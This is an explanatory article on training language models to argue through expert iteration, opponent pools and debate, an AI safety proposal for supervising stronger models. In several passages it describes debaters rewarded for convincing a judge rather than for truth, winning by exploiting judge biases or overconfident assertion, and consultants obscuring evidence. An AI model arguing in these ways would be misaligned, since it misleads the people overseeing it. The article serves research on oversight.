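# Self-training and opponent-pool training for improving language models at argumentation

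## What does it mean to train a language model to argue?

Self-training and opponent-pool training are two methods for making a language model better at arguing for a position. In self-training, the model produces many arguments, a scoring procedure ranks them, and developers train the model further on the highest-ranked ones. In opponent-pool training, the model argues against stored earlier versions of itself. Much of the interest in both methods comes from debate, a proposal in AI safety in which two models argue over a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which to believe. If debate works, people could supervise systems that know more than they do. Several groups have trained models on debates the models generated themselves. The evidence for opponent pools comes mostly from games and from language tasks other than debate.

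### Models, fine-tuning and checkpoints

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a strong argument on one run and a weak one on the next. Self-training depends on this variation because it works by selecting among different outputs.

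Developers can change a model's arguments by rewriting the prompt, without changing the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that text resembling those examples becomes more probable. After fine-tuning on winning speeches, a model tends to produce similar speeches without special instructions. Developers can also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. They can then load an earlier version of the model and have the current model debate it, which provides both a measure of progress and a supply of opponents.

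### One debate, from question to reward

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provides a good example of training a language model to argue. The model being trained, called the debater, started as a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The debate questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters can read the story, but the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, sees only the passages they quote. This gap in access stands in for the gap in knowledge between an advanced system and its human supervisor.

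One of their questions asks why a family is travelling together. The experimenters assign one copy of the model the answer that the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and another the answer that they hope to make money. Both copies write an opening speech without seeing the other's. The missionary copy quotes a character who looks forward to a good-sized community and plenty of babies. The money copy quotes the grandfather on the hundred million dollars his relatives are waiting to inherit. Each copy then reads both openings and writes a reply. The missionary copy argues that the grandfather was only airing a personal grievance, and the money copy argues that the talk of babies was about family size, not colonies. The judge receives all four speeches, with the order of the debaters shuffled, and returns a winner and a confidence between 50% and 100%.

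Each debater's reward is the judge's confidence in the answer it defends. If the judge puts 70% on the missionary answer, the debater defending it gets 0.7 and the opponent gets 0.3. To score an opening speech, the experimenters run the debate to its end and use the judge's final confidence. They then compare two speeches that defend the same side of the same question and fine-tune the model towards the one with the higher reward, so a debater gets no credit for being assigned the easier side. This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the training rewards convincing the judge, whether or not the judge ends up believing the truth.

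*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a different protocol. The debaters were human, most of them from a university debating team, and the human judge had a turn in each round to ask questions, state current probabilities and decide whether to continue. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. A final probability of 70% scores about −0.51 and 30% about −1.74, so the penalty steepens as the judge nears certainty about the other answer.

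Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single consultant argues without an opponent for an assigned answer, which is correct half of the time. They designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. Their judges picked the correct answer in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies, but the researchers found no difference between the formats when GPT-4 argued in place of humans. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, human judges were again more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

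A judge who tends to agree with whoever is speaking does poorly in consultancy, because always siding with the consultant would make the judge right exactly half the time. Before any fine-tuning, the GPT-4-Turbo judge of Arnesen and colleagues sided with the consultant 72% of the time. They therefore added a tougher comparison, double consultancy, in which the judge reads speeches for both answers side by side but neither speaker sees the other's. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap with debate, which suggests that much of debate's advantage over plain consultancy in their experiment came from hearing both sides, and less from rebuttal.

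In another, asymmetric format, one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and the judge decides whether to accept it. This suits open-ended tasks, such as designing an experiment, that don't come with two candidate answers. It also gives the critic an incentive to attack sound proposals, because the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects a proposal.

### Winning, arguing well and finding the truth

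Win rate and judge accuracy measure how well such training is going. Win rate is the share of debates that the judge awards to a debater, and judge accuracy is the share in which the judge picks the correct answer. A model debating a copy of itself wins half the time however good it is, so win rate is informative only against a different model. Arnesen and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament among their checkpoints, with each question debated twice and the sides swapped, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. They measured judge accuracy on debates between copies of the same checkpoint.

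A debater's win rate can rise while the judge's accuracy falls. In an invented example, 100 questions are each debated twice, with the sides swapped. When two copies of an old checkpoint debate, each wins half the time, and the judge picks the correct answer in 160 of the 200 debates, or 80%. A newer checkpoint has learned to state everything with total confidence, which sways the judge. Against the old checkpoint, it wins 95 of the 100 debates in which it defends the correct answer and 60 of the 100 in which it defends the wrong one, for a win rate of 77.5%. The judge is right in the 95 debates that the newer checkpoint wins with the correct answer and the 40 it loses with the wrong one, so accuracy drops to 135 out of 200, or 67.5%. If two copies of the newer checkpoint debated each other, the effects of their confidence might partly cancel out, so measuring accuracy only between copies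 of the same checkpoint can hide a trick that works equally well for both sides.

Arguing well is different again, and neither number measures it directly. Scholars of argument disagree about what it consists of. *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, sets out several competing views. For Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, an argument is good if it persuades its audience, so arguing well is very close to winning, at least until one asks how rational the audience is. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst hold that an argument is good if no opponent in a structured dialogue has a strategy that could undermine it. By that standard, a debater can win with a bad argument because the opponent missed the flaw. A debater can also argue well for an assigned answer that is false and deservedly lose.

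The error analysis by Michael and colleagues suggests how these aims interact in practice. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater defending the correct answer had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence, so better arguing would have helped the judge. In 33%, the judge had stopped too early, which no debater could have fixed. In consultancy, 52% of errors came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence, and more skill at obscuring it would make matters worse. The researchers conclude that skill should help the judge when the opponent is equally skilled and hurt when there is no opponent, but this prediction about trained debaters is based on a small group of people.

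### The 2018 debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced debate as a way of training models in *AI safety via debate* (2018), though readers often take the paper as advice to have two finished models argue before a person acts on their answer. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. Each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The model trains by self-play, debating its own current version. After training, a user can take the model's answer without running a debate, because having to defend its answers during training has already shaped which answers the model gives.

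Training by debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their example, two agents debate where someone should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration about every destination, but only has to follow this one line of argument to a point that is easy to check. An agent that opens with a poor destination loses to one that names a better place, so under perfect play the opening answer is already the best one.

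They make the reasoning precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Suppose one agent claims to know how many primes lie below about a million. The judge cannot count them, so the agent must also state how many fall in each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the halves is false too. The opponent points to that half, the agent splits it again, and after about 20 rounds the dispute has shrunk to whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. The paper proves more generally that, under perfect play, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A judge who sees only a single answer and its supporting evidence can settle problems in NP, which most theorists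 believe is a much smaller class. The paper stresses that this is an analogy. It assumes perfect play and a judge who never errs on the last step.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later made the link to self-play more rigorous. It shows that when a debate protocol has the required formal guarantees, the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computation. There is no such guarantee when the judge is a human or a language model.

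In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues completed in 2018, two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and each committed to a claim about which digit it was, one true and one false. Instead of using language, they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, an image classifier that never saw the whole picture. A search program, rather than trained debaters, chose the pixels by simulating 10,000 continuations per move. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, while the honest player won 88.9% of the time when the six pixels were chosen in debate. That figure fell to 74.4% if the dishonest player could change its claim midway. The result supports the claim that near-perfect play can favour honesty in a simple game, but it is not evidence about whether fine-tuning would bring a language model close to perfect play.

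In the proposed game nobody has to lie, since both agents choose what to argue for. Most later experiments assign the answers instead, so that an experimenter who knows which side is right can measure judge accuracy. The 2018 digit experiment also assigned answers, on the reasoning that if honesty beats every possible lie, an agent trained to play well would become honest. But a debater trained on assigned answers argues the wrong side half the time and earns reward for defending it. Such training can show whether better advocates leave the judge better informed, but not whether a model comes to give honest answers because dishonest ones lose, which was the effect the 2018 proposal sought.

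Irving and colleagues also described a way self-play might go wrong. Agents could learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments because they no longer meet any, and then lose when one reappears. One obvious response is to keep training against old opponents.

### A suggestion in a comment thread

The combination of methods examined here, fine-tuning on the best arguments together with a stored league of past models, appeared in an online discussion. On 1 July 2023, Bricman and Feeney posted an announcement of their booklet, *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I* (2023), which describes DebateGPT, a language model trained by self-play, and ArgRank, an automatic procedure that scored its debates. One reader replied that he would like a version for engineers, explaining how the reward worked, how the training ran and what happened along the way. He found the scoring clever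 but expensive, and he could not find evidence in the booklet that the models had become better at arguing.

Paul Bricman largely conceded the point, writing that "preliminary results are poor" and that the aim had been just to get the ideas running. Bricman and colleagues report in the booklet that the final model beat the model they had started from in 59% of 64 debates, or about 38 wins. A fair coin would do at least that well roughly one time in twelve. Their scoring procedure agreed with human verdicts in only 54% of test debates, close to chance, so if it also decided those wins, they are weak evidence about the quality of the arguments.

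The project had used its scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, updating the whole model after each batch of debates. In the same reply, Bricman said he now preferred to fine-tune on the top-scoring utterances "as a kind of expert iteration", a term for repeated rounds of sampling many outputs, keeping the best and training on them. He would use a parameter-efficient method, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original model unchanged. He would then need to store only the adapter for each past version of the debater, which would make it feasible to keep many past versions and train against them as a league. He also planned to replace the scoring procedure with established methods from computational argumentation, the formal study of how arguments attack and support one another.

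The reader had a second objection, which changing the training method does not address. He thought the connection between winning an argument and finding the truth was easy to break, in people as well as in machines. When Bricman asked whether he meant deception, he said he was thinking more of the exploitation of biases. A model might search for arguments in what looks like good faith and still drift towards whatever the evaluation rewards besides truth.

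Bricman's suggestion was a couple of sentences long and included no number of samples per question, no rule for picking opponents from the league, and no experiment. The case for each part therefore has to come from other people's work, much of which had different aims.

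## How does a model learn from its own best arguments?

Expert iteration, the first half of Bricman's suggestion, requires a model that can write several different speeches for the same position and a scorer that can rank them. One version of the procedure for debate works as follows.

1. Choose a set of questions with two opposing answers each, and assign the current debater to each answer in turn.
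2. At one turn of the debate, sample N speeches for the same position. The prompt contains the question, the assigned answer and everything both sides have said so far.
3. Score every speech, for instance by playing the debate to its end and recording the judge's confidence in the assigned answer.
4. Keep the highest-scoring speech of the N, or the highest few, and discard the rest.
5. Fine-tune the debater on the kept speeches.
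6. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned debater, and stop when its win rate against earlier checkpoints no longer rises.

Steps 2 to 4 are best-of-N sampling, which developers also use without any training. It multiplies the compute needed for each answer by N. After step 5, the model's first attempt should be closer in quality to the best of N attempts before training.

Step 5 uses the ordinary loss of supervised training. Write x for a prompt, y for a kept speech and π(y | x) for the probability that the model writes y after x. Training then minimises

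L = − Σ log π(y | x), summed over all kept pairs (x, y).

The model writes one token at a time, so log π(y | x) is a sum with one term per token. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so the least likely tokens in a winning speech each add the most to the loss.

A debate transcript also contains the opponent's words, and the sum has to exclude them, or the debater would learn to write the other side's case. *WHALE* (2026), a recipe for tuning a model together with the software around it, similarly computes its loss only on the tokens the model generated. The model still reads user prompts and tool results, but they don't count toward the loss.

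### From tree search to selection

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. Their expert was a tree search that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. They trained a neural network, the apprentice, to imitate the expert's moves without searching. Then they used the apprentice to guide the search, which made the expert stronger, and trained a new apprentice on its moves. Guided search beat unguided search in 97% of games, whereas doubling the number of simulations won only 56%. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move. AlphaGo Zero used an independently developed version of the same algorithm to play Go.

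Searching through possible speeches in this way is much harder, because there are vastly more of them than moves in Hex and no rule determines who has won. The language-model versions replaced search with selection, so the "expert" is the same model given several attempts and a scorer. Zelikman and colleagues' *STaR* (2022) has a model write out its reasoning and a final answer, keeps the reasoning that reaches the known correct answer, and fine-tunes on it. When the model fails, it receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. A debater is always given an answer to justify, as in this second step, but half the time that answer is wrong.

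Gulcehre and colleagues' ReST (2023) alternated between sampling a batch of outputs from the current model and training on that batch. Researchers now often call this family of methods rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that STaR takes one answer per question and retrains from the original model in every round, while the version they study takes several answers per question and continues from the current model.

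Tree search could find strong moves that the apprentice would seldom have played, but best-of-N selection can only pick from speeches the model already writes. Repeated rounds can still take a model some way from where it began. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3 4B, for five rounds on its own valid solutions to planning puzzles. The number of puzzles it solved nearly tripled in two of the three domains and rose fivefold in the third. On puzzles about rearranging stacked blocks, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, and the final one found many of up to 35. The researchers tested the model on the same puzzles that supplied its training data, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on new ones. They also had a program that could check every plan with certainty, and no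 such program exists for arguments.

### How hard selection pushes

Anthony and colleagues observed that learning speed depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and on how closely the next apprentice matches the expert. With best-of-N, a short calculation gives the expert's advantage over the apprentice.

A speech's quantile u is the fraction of the model's speeches for the same position that it outscores, so u = 0.9 means it scores higher than 90% of them. If scores never tie, the quantile of a single random speech is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N random speeches falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Its quantile therefore has density N·u^(N−1), compared with 1 for a single speech, and averages N/(N+1).

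The KL divergence is the average, over selected speeches, of the logarithm of the ratio between these two densities:

KL = E[ln(N·u^(N−1))] = ln N + (N−1)·E[ln u].

For selected speeches, the average of ln u is −1/N, so

KL = ln N − (N−1)/N.

With N = 4, this gives 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the selected speech is at quantile 0.8 on average. With N = 16, it gives 1.84 nats and quantile 0.94. Quadrupling the number of samples therefore nearly triples the divergence and raises the average quantile by 0.14. It also reduces the chance that the selected speech comes from the worse half of the model's output from one in 16 to one in 65,536.

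Selecting the best of N speeches makes any given speech at most N times as likely as before. If the model writes a certain brilliant rebuttal once in a million attempts, one round with N = 16 raises that to at most 16 in a million.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. It is accurate when the N outputs are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long speeches, and when scores don't tie. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats however large N becomes. Ties also lower the divergence. If a judge returns only "win" or "lose" and half of all speeches win, best-of-4 moves the distribution by about 0.46 nats instead of 0.64, because the winners are interchangeable.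 A judge who gives graded confidence can select more finely. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of N outscores a fresh single sample at most N/(N+1) of the time, or 80% for N = 4. That limits how much the score improves, and the argument itself may improve less.

The effect compounds over rounds. If fine-tuning reproduced the best-of-4 distribution perfectly, a second round would pick the best of four speeches that were each already the best of four, which is equivalent to best-of-16 with half the samples. Five such rounds would match best-of-1,024, with a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the original model. Real fine-tuning reproduces the distribution less perfectly, and in debate the scores shift when the opponent changes. Still, a developer who chooses a small N for safety and runs many rounds may select very strongly, including for speeches that the scorer overrates by mistake.

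### Keeping winners is a policy-gradient step

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to increase its expected reward. Policy-gradient methods do this by computing the gradient ∇, the direction in which to change the weights so that the expected reward rises fastest. The expected reward is the sum over all possible speeches of π(y | x)·r(y), where r(y) is the reward for speech y. Since ∇π = π·∇log π, its gradient is

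E[ r(y) · ∇log π(y | x) ].

REINFORCE, the classic method of this kind, estimates the average from samples. Now let r be 1 for a speech that wins and 0 for one that loses. If W of the N sampled speeches win, the losing terms vanish, and the estimate becomes

(W/N) × the average of ∇log π(y | x) over the winners.

The second factor is exactly the step that fine-tuning on the winners would take. With two winners among eight speeches, REINFORCE moves in the same direction as fine-tuning, a quarter as far. Corrêa and colleagues prove this equivalence and extend it to samples from earlier versions of a model. Each of those samples needs an importance weight, which is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Simple expert iteration takes many steps on one batch without these weights, so it is equivalent to REINFORCE on the first step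 and then gradually diverges from it.

Discarding the losing speeches doesn't bias that first step. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own samples. With only a few samples, though, subtracting a constant changes which speeches the model learns from. Suppose seven speeches out of eight win, and the eighth loses because the opponent exposed a false quotation. Fine-tuning on the winners makes those seven speeches more likely but doesn't directly make the false quotation less likely. Subtracting the average reward of 0.875 gives each winner a weight of +0.125 and the loser a weight of −0.875, so the loss counts as much as the seven wins combined.

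Simply giving losing samples negative weight in the fine-tuning loss doesn't work, because training can keep lowering the loss forever by pushing their probability closer to zero. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *RIFT* that this makes training collapse, so they reshaped the loss to keep it bounded. Their method, which learns from all samples, consistently beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning on mathematical benchmarks.

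### Preference pairs and online reinforcement learning

Imagine that four speeches for the same position earn judge confidences of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Expert iteration keeps the first and ignores the other three. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) could pair the first, y⁺, with the last, y⁻, and minimise

−log σ( β·[ log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] ).

Here π₀ is a frozen reference copy of the model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the reference. Each log ratio measures how much more likely a speech has become since training began. The loss falls as the winning speech's log ratio rises relative to the losing speech's. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can fall even while both speeches become less likely. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters with a modified DPO that includes a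 small term favouring a higher probability for the winning speech.

Online reinforcement learning samples new speeches from the current model throughout training, instead of once per round. Two of the main methods are PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the mean reward of a group of samples, which it subtracts from each sample's reward before dividing by the group's standard deviation. The rewards for the four speeches above have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so the speeches get weights of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Both methods clip their updates, which limits the benefit of changing any token's probability too far at once.

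Xiong and colleagues compared these methods on mathematics problems with checkable answers, training on a pool of about 860,000 problems. The table gives each method's average accuracy over three benchmarks, in percent. RAFT is their name for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and RAFT++ adds importance weights and clipping.

| Training method | Learns from failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
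|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | not reported |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Training on successes alone came within a point of the best standard method. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, until its outputs became less varied and GRPO overtook it. The researchers traced most of GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE to its ignoring problems on which every attempt fails. Those attempts all receive the same reward, so GRPO gives them zero weight.

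Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a larger gap. He trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 100 number puzzles, comparing 27 configurations of rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a single GRPO recipe. GRPO still scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on held-out puzzles, and one round of fine-tuning barely improved on the untrained model. That round used samples drawn once, from the original model, whereas Xiong and colleagues drew new ones at every iteration. When Chaudhry repeated the sampling for three rounds, he closed 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. That gain is not much larger than the 2.3 points by which the same model's score could vary between machines, and the experiment covers only one artificial task and one model. Still, it suggests that a developer who runs expert iteration for only a round or two should expect less improvement than the table shows.

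GRPO made the model much more likely to solve a puzzle on a single attempt, but it did not widen the range of puzzles the model could solve, either. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 sampled puzzles, the untrained model solved 98% and the GRPO models solved about 96%. Training might similarly help a debater write consistently at the level of its better speeches, without teaching it any argument it could not have produced before.

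One result points the other way. *HexIt* (2026) describes a model that learns to divide solid shapes into six-sided blocks. Expert iteration improved the model, while every policy-gradient update the researchers tried made it worse, although the comparison was small and used a single starting point. Developers can also combine the methods. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for controlling physical agents, adds a round of rejection sampling with N = 4 between two stages of reinforcement learning. This round turned what the model had learned in the first stage into about a million examples for training a fresh copy.

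None of these comparisons involved debate, and most relied on answers or solutions that a program could check. A judge's verdict is noisier, so learning from failures could help less in debate, because some of the speeches that training discourages would be good ones that the judge scored too low. Keeping only the top speech has the same weakness, since a speech can get the top score by luck.

### Which speech won the debate?

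A debate verdict comes after several speeches by each side, so it is harder to determine which speeches led to the result than in mathematics, where one answer gets one score. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) lists this problem, called credit assignment, among the persistent difficulties of reinforcement learning, especially when outcomes arrive late.

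The crude solution is to train on every speech by the winning side. Suppose that in 1,000 debates, half of the debater's openings are strong and lead to a win 70% of the time, and half are weak and lead to a win 50% of the time. The training set then contains 350 strong openings and 250 weak ones. The share of weak openings has dropped from 50% to 42%, so training pushes the model in the right direction. But it also reinforces 250 weak openings from debates the model won because it replied well later or because the opponent missed the flaw, and 150 strong openings are discarded. The signal is weaker in debates with more speeches, because each speech has less effect on the verdict.

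A more precise method freezes the transcript before one speech, samples several alternatives for that speech, and plays the debate to the end from each one. Differences in the final score then come from the speech and from chance in what follows. Averaging over m continuations divides the random error by √m but takes m times as much compute. The opening is the hardest speech to score this way because the most debate follows it.

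Training can also exclude bad steps without discarding the whole transcript. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained a programming agent on its attempts to repair software. A second model marked the mistaken steps, which were excluded from the training loss but stayed in the text the agent read, so the agent learned to recover from errors without learning to make them. This raised the share of problems solved by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% for discarding failed attempts. A debater trained this way could learn from the reply that repaired its blunder in a debate it won, without learning to imitate the blunder. The method depends on a critic that can recognise blunders, and a model that could do that reliably for arguments would already be a good judge.

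Even a speech that is correctly credited with a win can contain both good and bad material. The loss covers every token of a kept speech, so if a speech wins with three sound points and one invented detail, the debater learns to write the invented detail along with the sound points.

### Correcting for the easier side

Some answers are easier to defend, often because they are true. Suppose four speeches for the easier answer to a question score 0.85, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75, and four for the harder answer score 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15. Selecting the best four of the eight would keep every speech for the easier answer, including the weakest, and none for the harder one. The debater would learn little about what separates a good speech from a bad one. Comparing each speech only with others for the same answer would keep the best of each group, the 0.85 and the 0.25, even though the 0.25 speech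 probably lost its debate.

The speeches should also come from the same turn and answer the same transcript. Otherwise a reply might score well because it answered a poor opening. GRPO makes the same correction when it subtracts the mean score of a group that shares one prompt. Plain rejection sampling that keeps everything above a fixed standard doesn't make this correction, so it can favor easier prompts. In Chaudhry's mixed set, about a third of the puzzles were hard for the model, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions kept for fine-tuning.

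When speeches are compared within a group, one usually comes out best even if the differences are noise. Four speeches for a hopeless position might score 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it gives them the same weights as speeches that score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so it makes sense to drop groups whose scores barely differ. Similarly, Xiong and colleagues found that in mathematics, dropping the problems the model always got wrong gave plain REINFORCE its largest improvement.

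The correction also affects honesty. If a judge tends to favour true answers, ranking all the speeches together would fill the training set mostly with arguments for true answers. Ranking them within each side gives the best arguments for the false answer equal weight. This is the right choice for training a skilful advocate, but it removes one of the few ways in which training on assigned answers could have favoured the truth.

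### Self-play fine-tuning involves no debate

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, trains a model on reference answers, usually written by people, rather than on its own best arguments. The model's previous checkpoint answers each prompt, and DPO trains the new model to prefer the reference answer. The previous checkpoint is an opponent only in that it supplies the rejected answers. The two models never argue, and nobody judges which answer is more convincing. SPIN therefore needs good reference text instead of the scorer that expert iteration requires.

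SPIN's training signal also runs out as the model's answers approach the reference. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, identify this shrinking gap between preferred and rejected answers as a weakness of existing self-training methods. Expert iteration has no fixed target, so a debater could in principle become better than any human example, at least by its judge's assessment.

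*Argunauts Training Phase II* (2025), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a project that applied SPIN to analyzing arguments rather than debating. The project taught a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights to reconstruct arguments in Argdown, a notation for premises and conclusions. The new model did better on logical reasoning tests than the supervised model it started from, rising from 1.4 to 5.8 on one of them, but its score for reproducing an argument's exact structure fell from 44.0 to 17.1.

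## How is the better argument identified?

Expert iteration, preference pairs and reinforcement learning all need a scorer that ranks one speech above another. Since no rule or program can determine which argument is better, developers must first decide what "better" means and then find a way to measure it.

### What argument quality can mean

Wachsmuth (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed the existing theories and arranged them into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions. These are overall quality, three main dimensions and 11 narrower ones grouped under those three. Cogency is logical quality, which requires premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Effectiveness is rhetorical quality, the power to persuade an audience, and it depends on clarity, credibility, appropriateness, emotional appeal and arrangement.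 Reasonableness is dialectical quality, or how well the argument helps to settle the wider dispute, including whether it answers objections.

Suppose a speaker argues that a city should ban cars from its centre because less traffic means cleaner air. The premise is acceptable and relevant but not sufficient, because it ignores the ban's drawbacks. A story about a child with asthma would make the speech more effective without making it more cogent. If the opponent has already shown that the buses cannot carry the extra passengers, just repeating the point about clean air is unreasonable in the dialectical sense, however cogent the point was the first time.

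Most collections of human ratings cover only part of this. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) lists the dimensions each dataset covers, and several cover just one, such as the clarity of a student essay. For one of the largest datasets, described in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), Gretz, Friedman and colleagues at IBM collected ratings of 30,497 short arguments. Annotators said whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument in a speech on the topic, regardless of their own opinion (*Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction*, 2022). In an older dataset, annotators chose the more convincing of two arguments, and in another, the score reflects how easily a reader can interpret the argument. The arguments in these three datasets are about a sentence long and have no replies. A scorer trained on such data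 would learn which sentences sound suitable for a speech, but little about which speech best answers an opponent's case.

People can judge argument quality fairly consistently. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), Toledo, Gretz and colleagues had annotators rate 6,300 arguments one at a time and independently compare 14,000 pairs, and the results of the two methods largely agreed. However, *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of 83 papers, still identifies differing notions of quality and the subjectivity of raters as the main obstacles to reliable assessment. It recommends teaching models these notions systematically during fine-tuning instead of just asking them in a prompt which argument is good.

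### A judge's verdict or probability

The simplest reward is the judge's verdict: 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), which tests language models against human ratings of whole debate speeches, criticises picking a winner as a coarse measure that hides much information. A probability is finer. A developer can ask the judge to write one down, or can read the probabilities that a model judge assigns to the labels "A" and "B" as its next token and compute

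r(A) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Such numbers are seldom well calibrated, so a judge who gives 90% is not right 90% of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident as a judge, while human judges reading the same transcripts were underconfident. Overconfidence alone does not harm best-of-N selection, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. It matters more for policy-gradient training, where the size of the reward determines the size of the update. If a judge gives 0.98 to a good speech and 0.99 to an excellent one, the model learns almost nothing from the difference. Developers can transform the scores before training, and Arnesen and colleagues, who fine-tuned their judge, compared several ways of doing so.

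Model judges also have biases unrelated to the argument. In the same 2024 experiments, they favoured longer speeches, text they had written themselves, speeches in certain positions and, in consultancy, whatever the consultant was defending. Developers try to counter this with detailed instructions. The judge prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) ranks direct clashes first among its criteria. The judge has to list each major disagreement, quote both sides on it, and assess the logic and the evidence. *Debatrix* (2024) instead has the judge analyse each speech as it arrives, using its own notes on the earlier speeches, and give a verdict only at the end.

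Another common remedy is to average several judges, which works only if they make different mistakes. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) compares six models' ratings of 4,000 turns of simulated debate on four criteria: giving the right amount of information, being truthful and well supported, being relevant, and being clear. On the first three, any two models' scores correlated at roughly 0.65 to 0.91. The models agreed much less with the competition's official annotators, and least on truth and support, where the best model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.29. The organisers' baseline reached 0.38 with a recall of 100%, which is what a judge would get by approving every response. In one debate, the system was supposed to challenge a user who said the Earth is round, but agreed instead. All six models passed this response on every criterion, while the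 annotators failed it on every criterion.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge better. But models from the same company agreed especially closely, so adding a second one to a panel would provide little independent evidence.

### Correcting for position

Suppose a judge gives a speech 0.65 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. The average, 0.55, is a better estimate of the speech's strength than either score alone. The opposing speech gets 0.35 and 0.55, which average to 0.45, so the averaged scores still add up to 1. Coming first raises a speech's score by 0.10 with this judge. Without averaging, a weaker speech with a true strength of 0.50 could score 0.60 by coming first and beat the better speech, which scored 0.45 from second place. Selection would then put the weaker speech into the training set.

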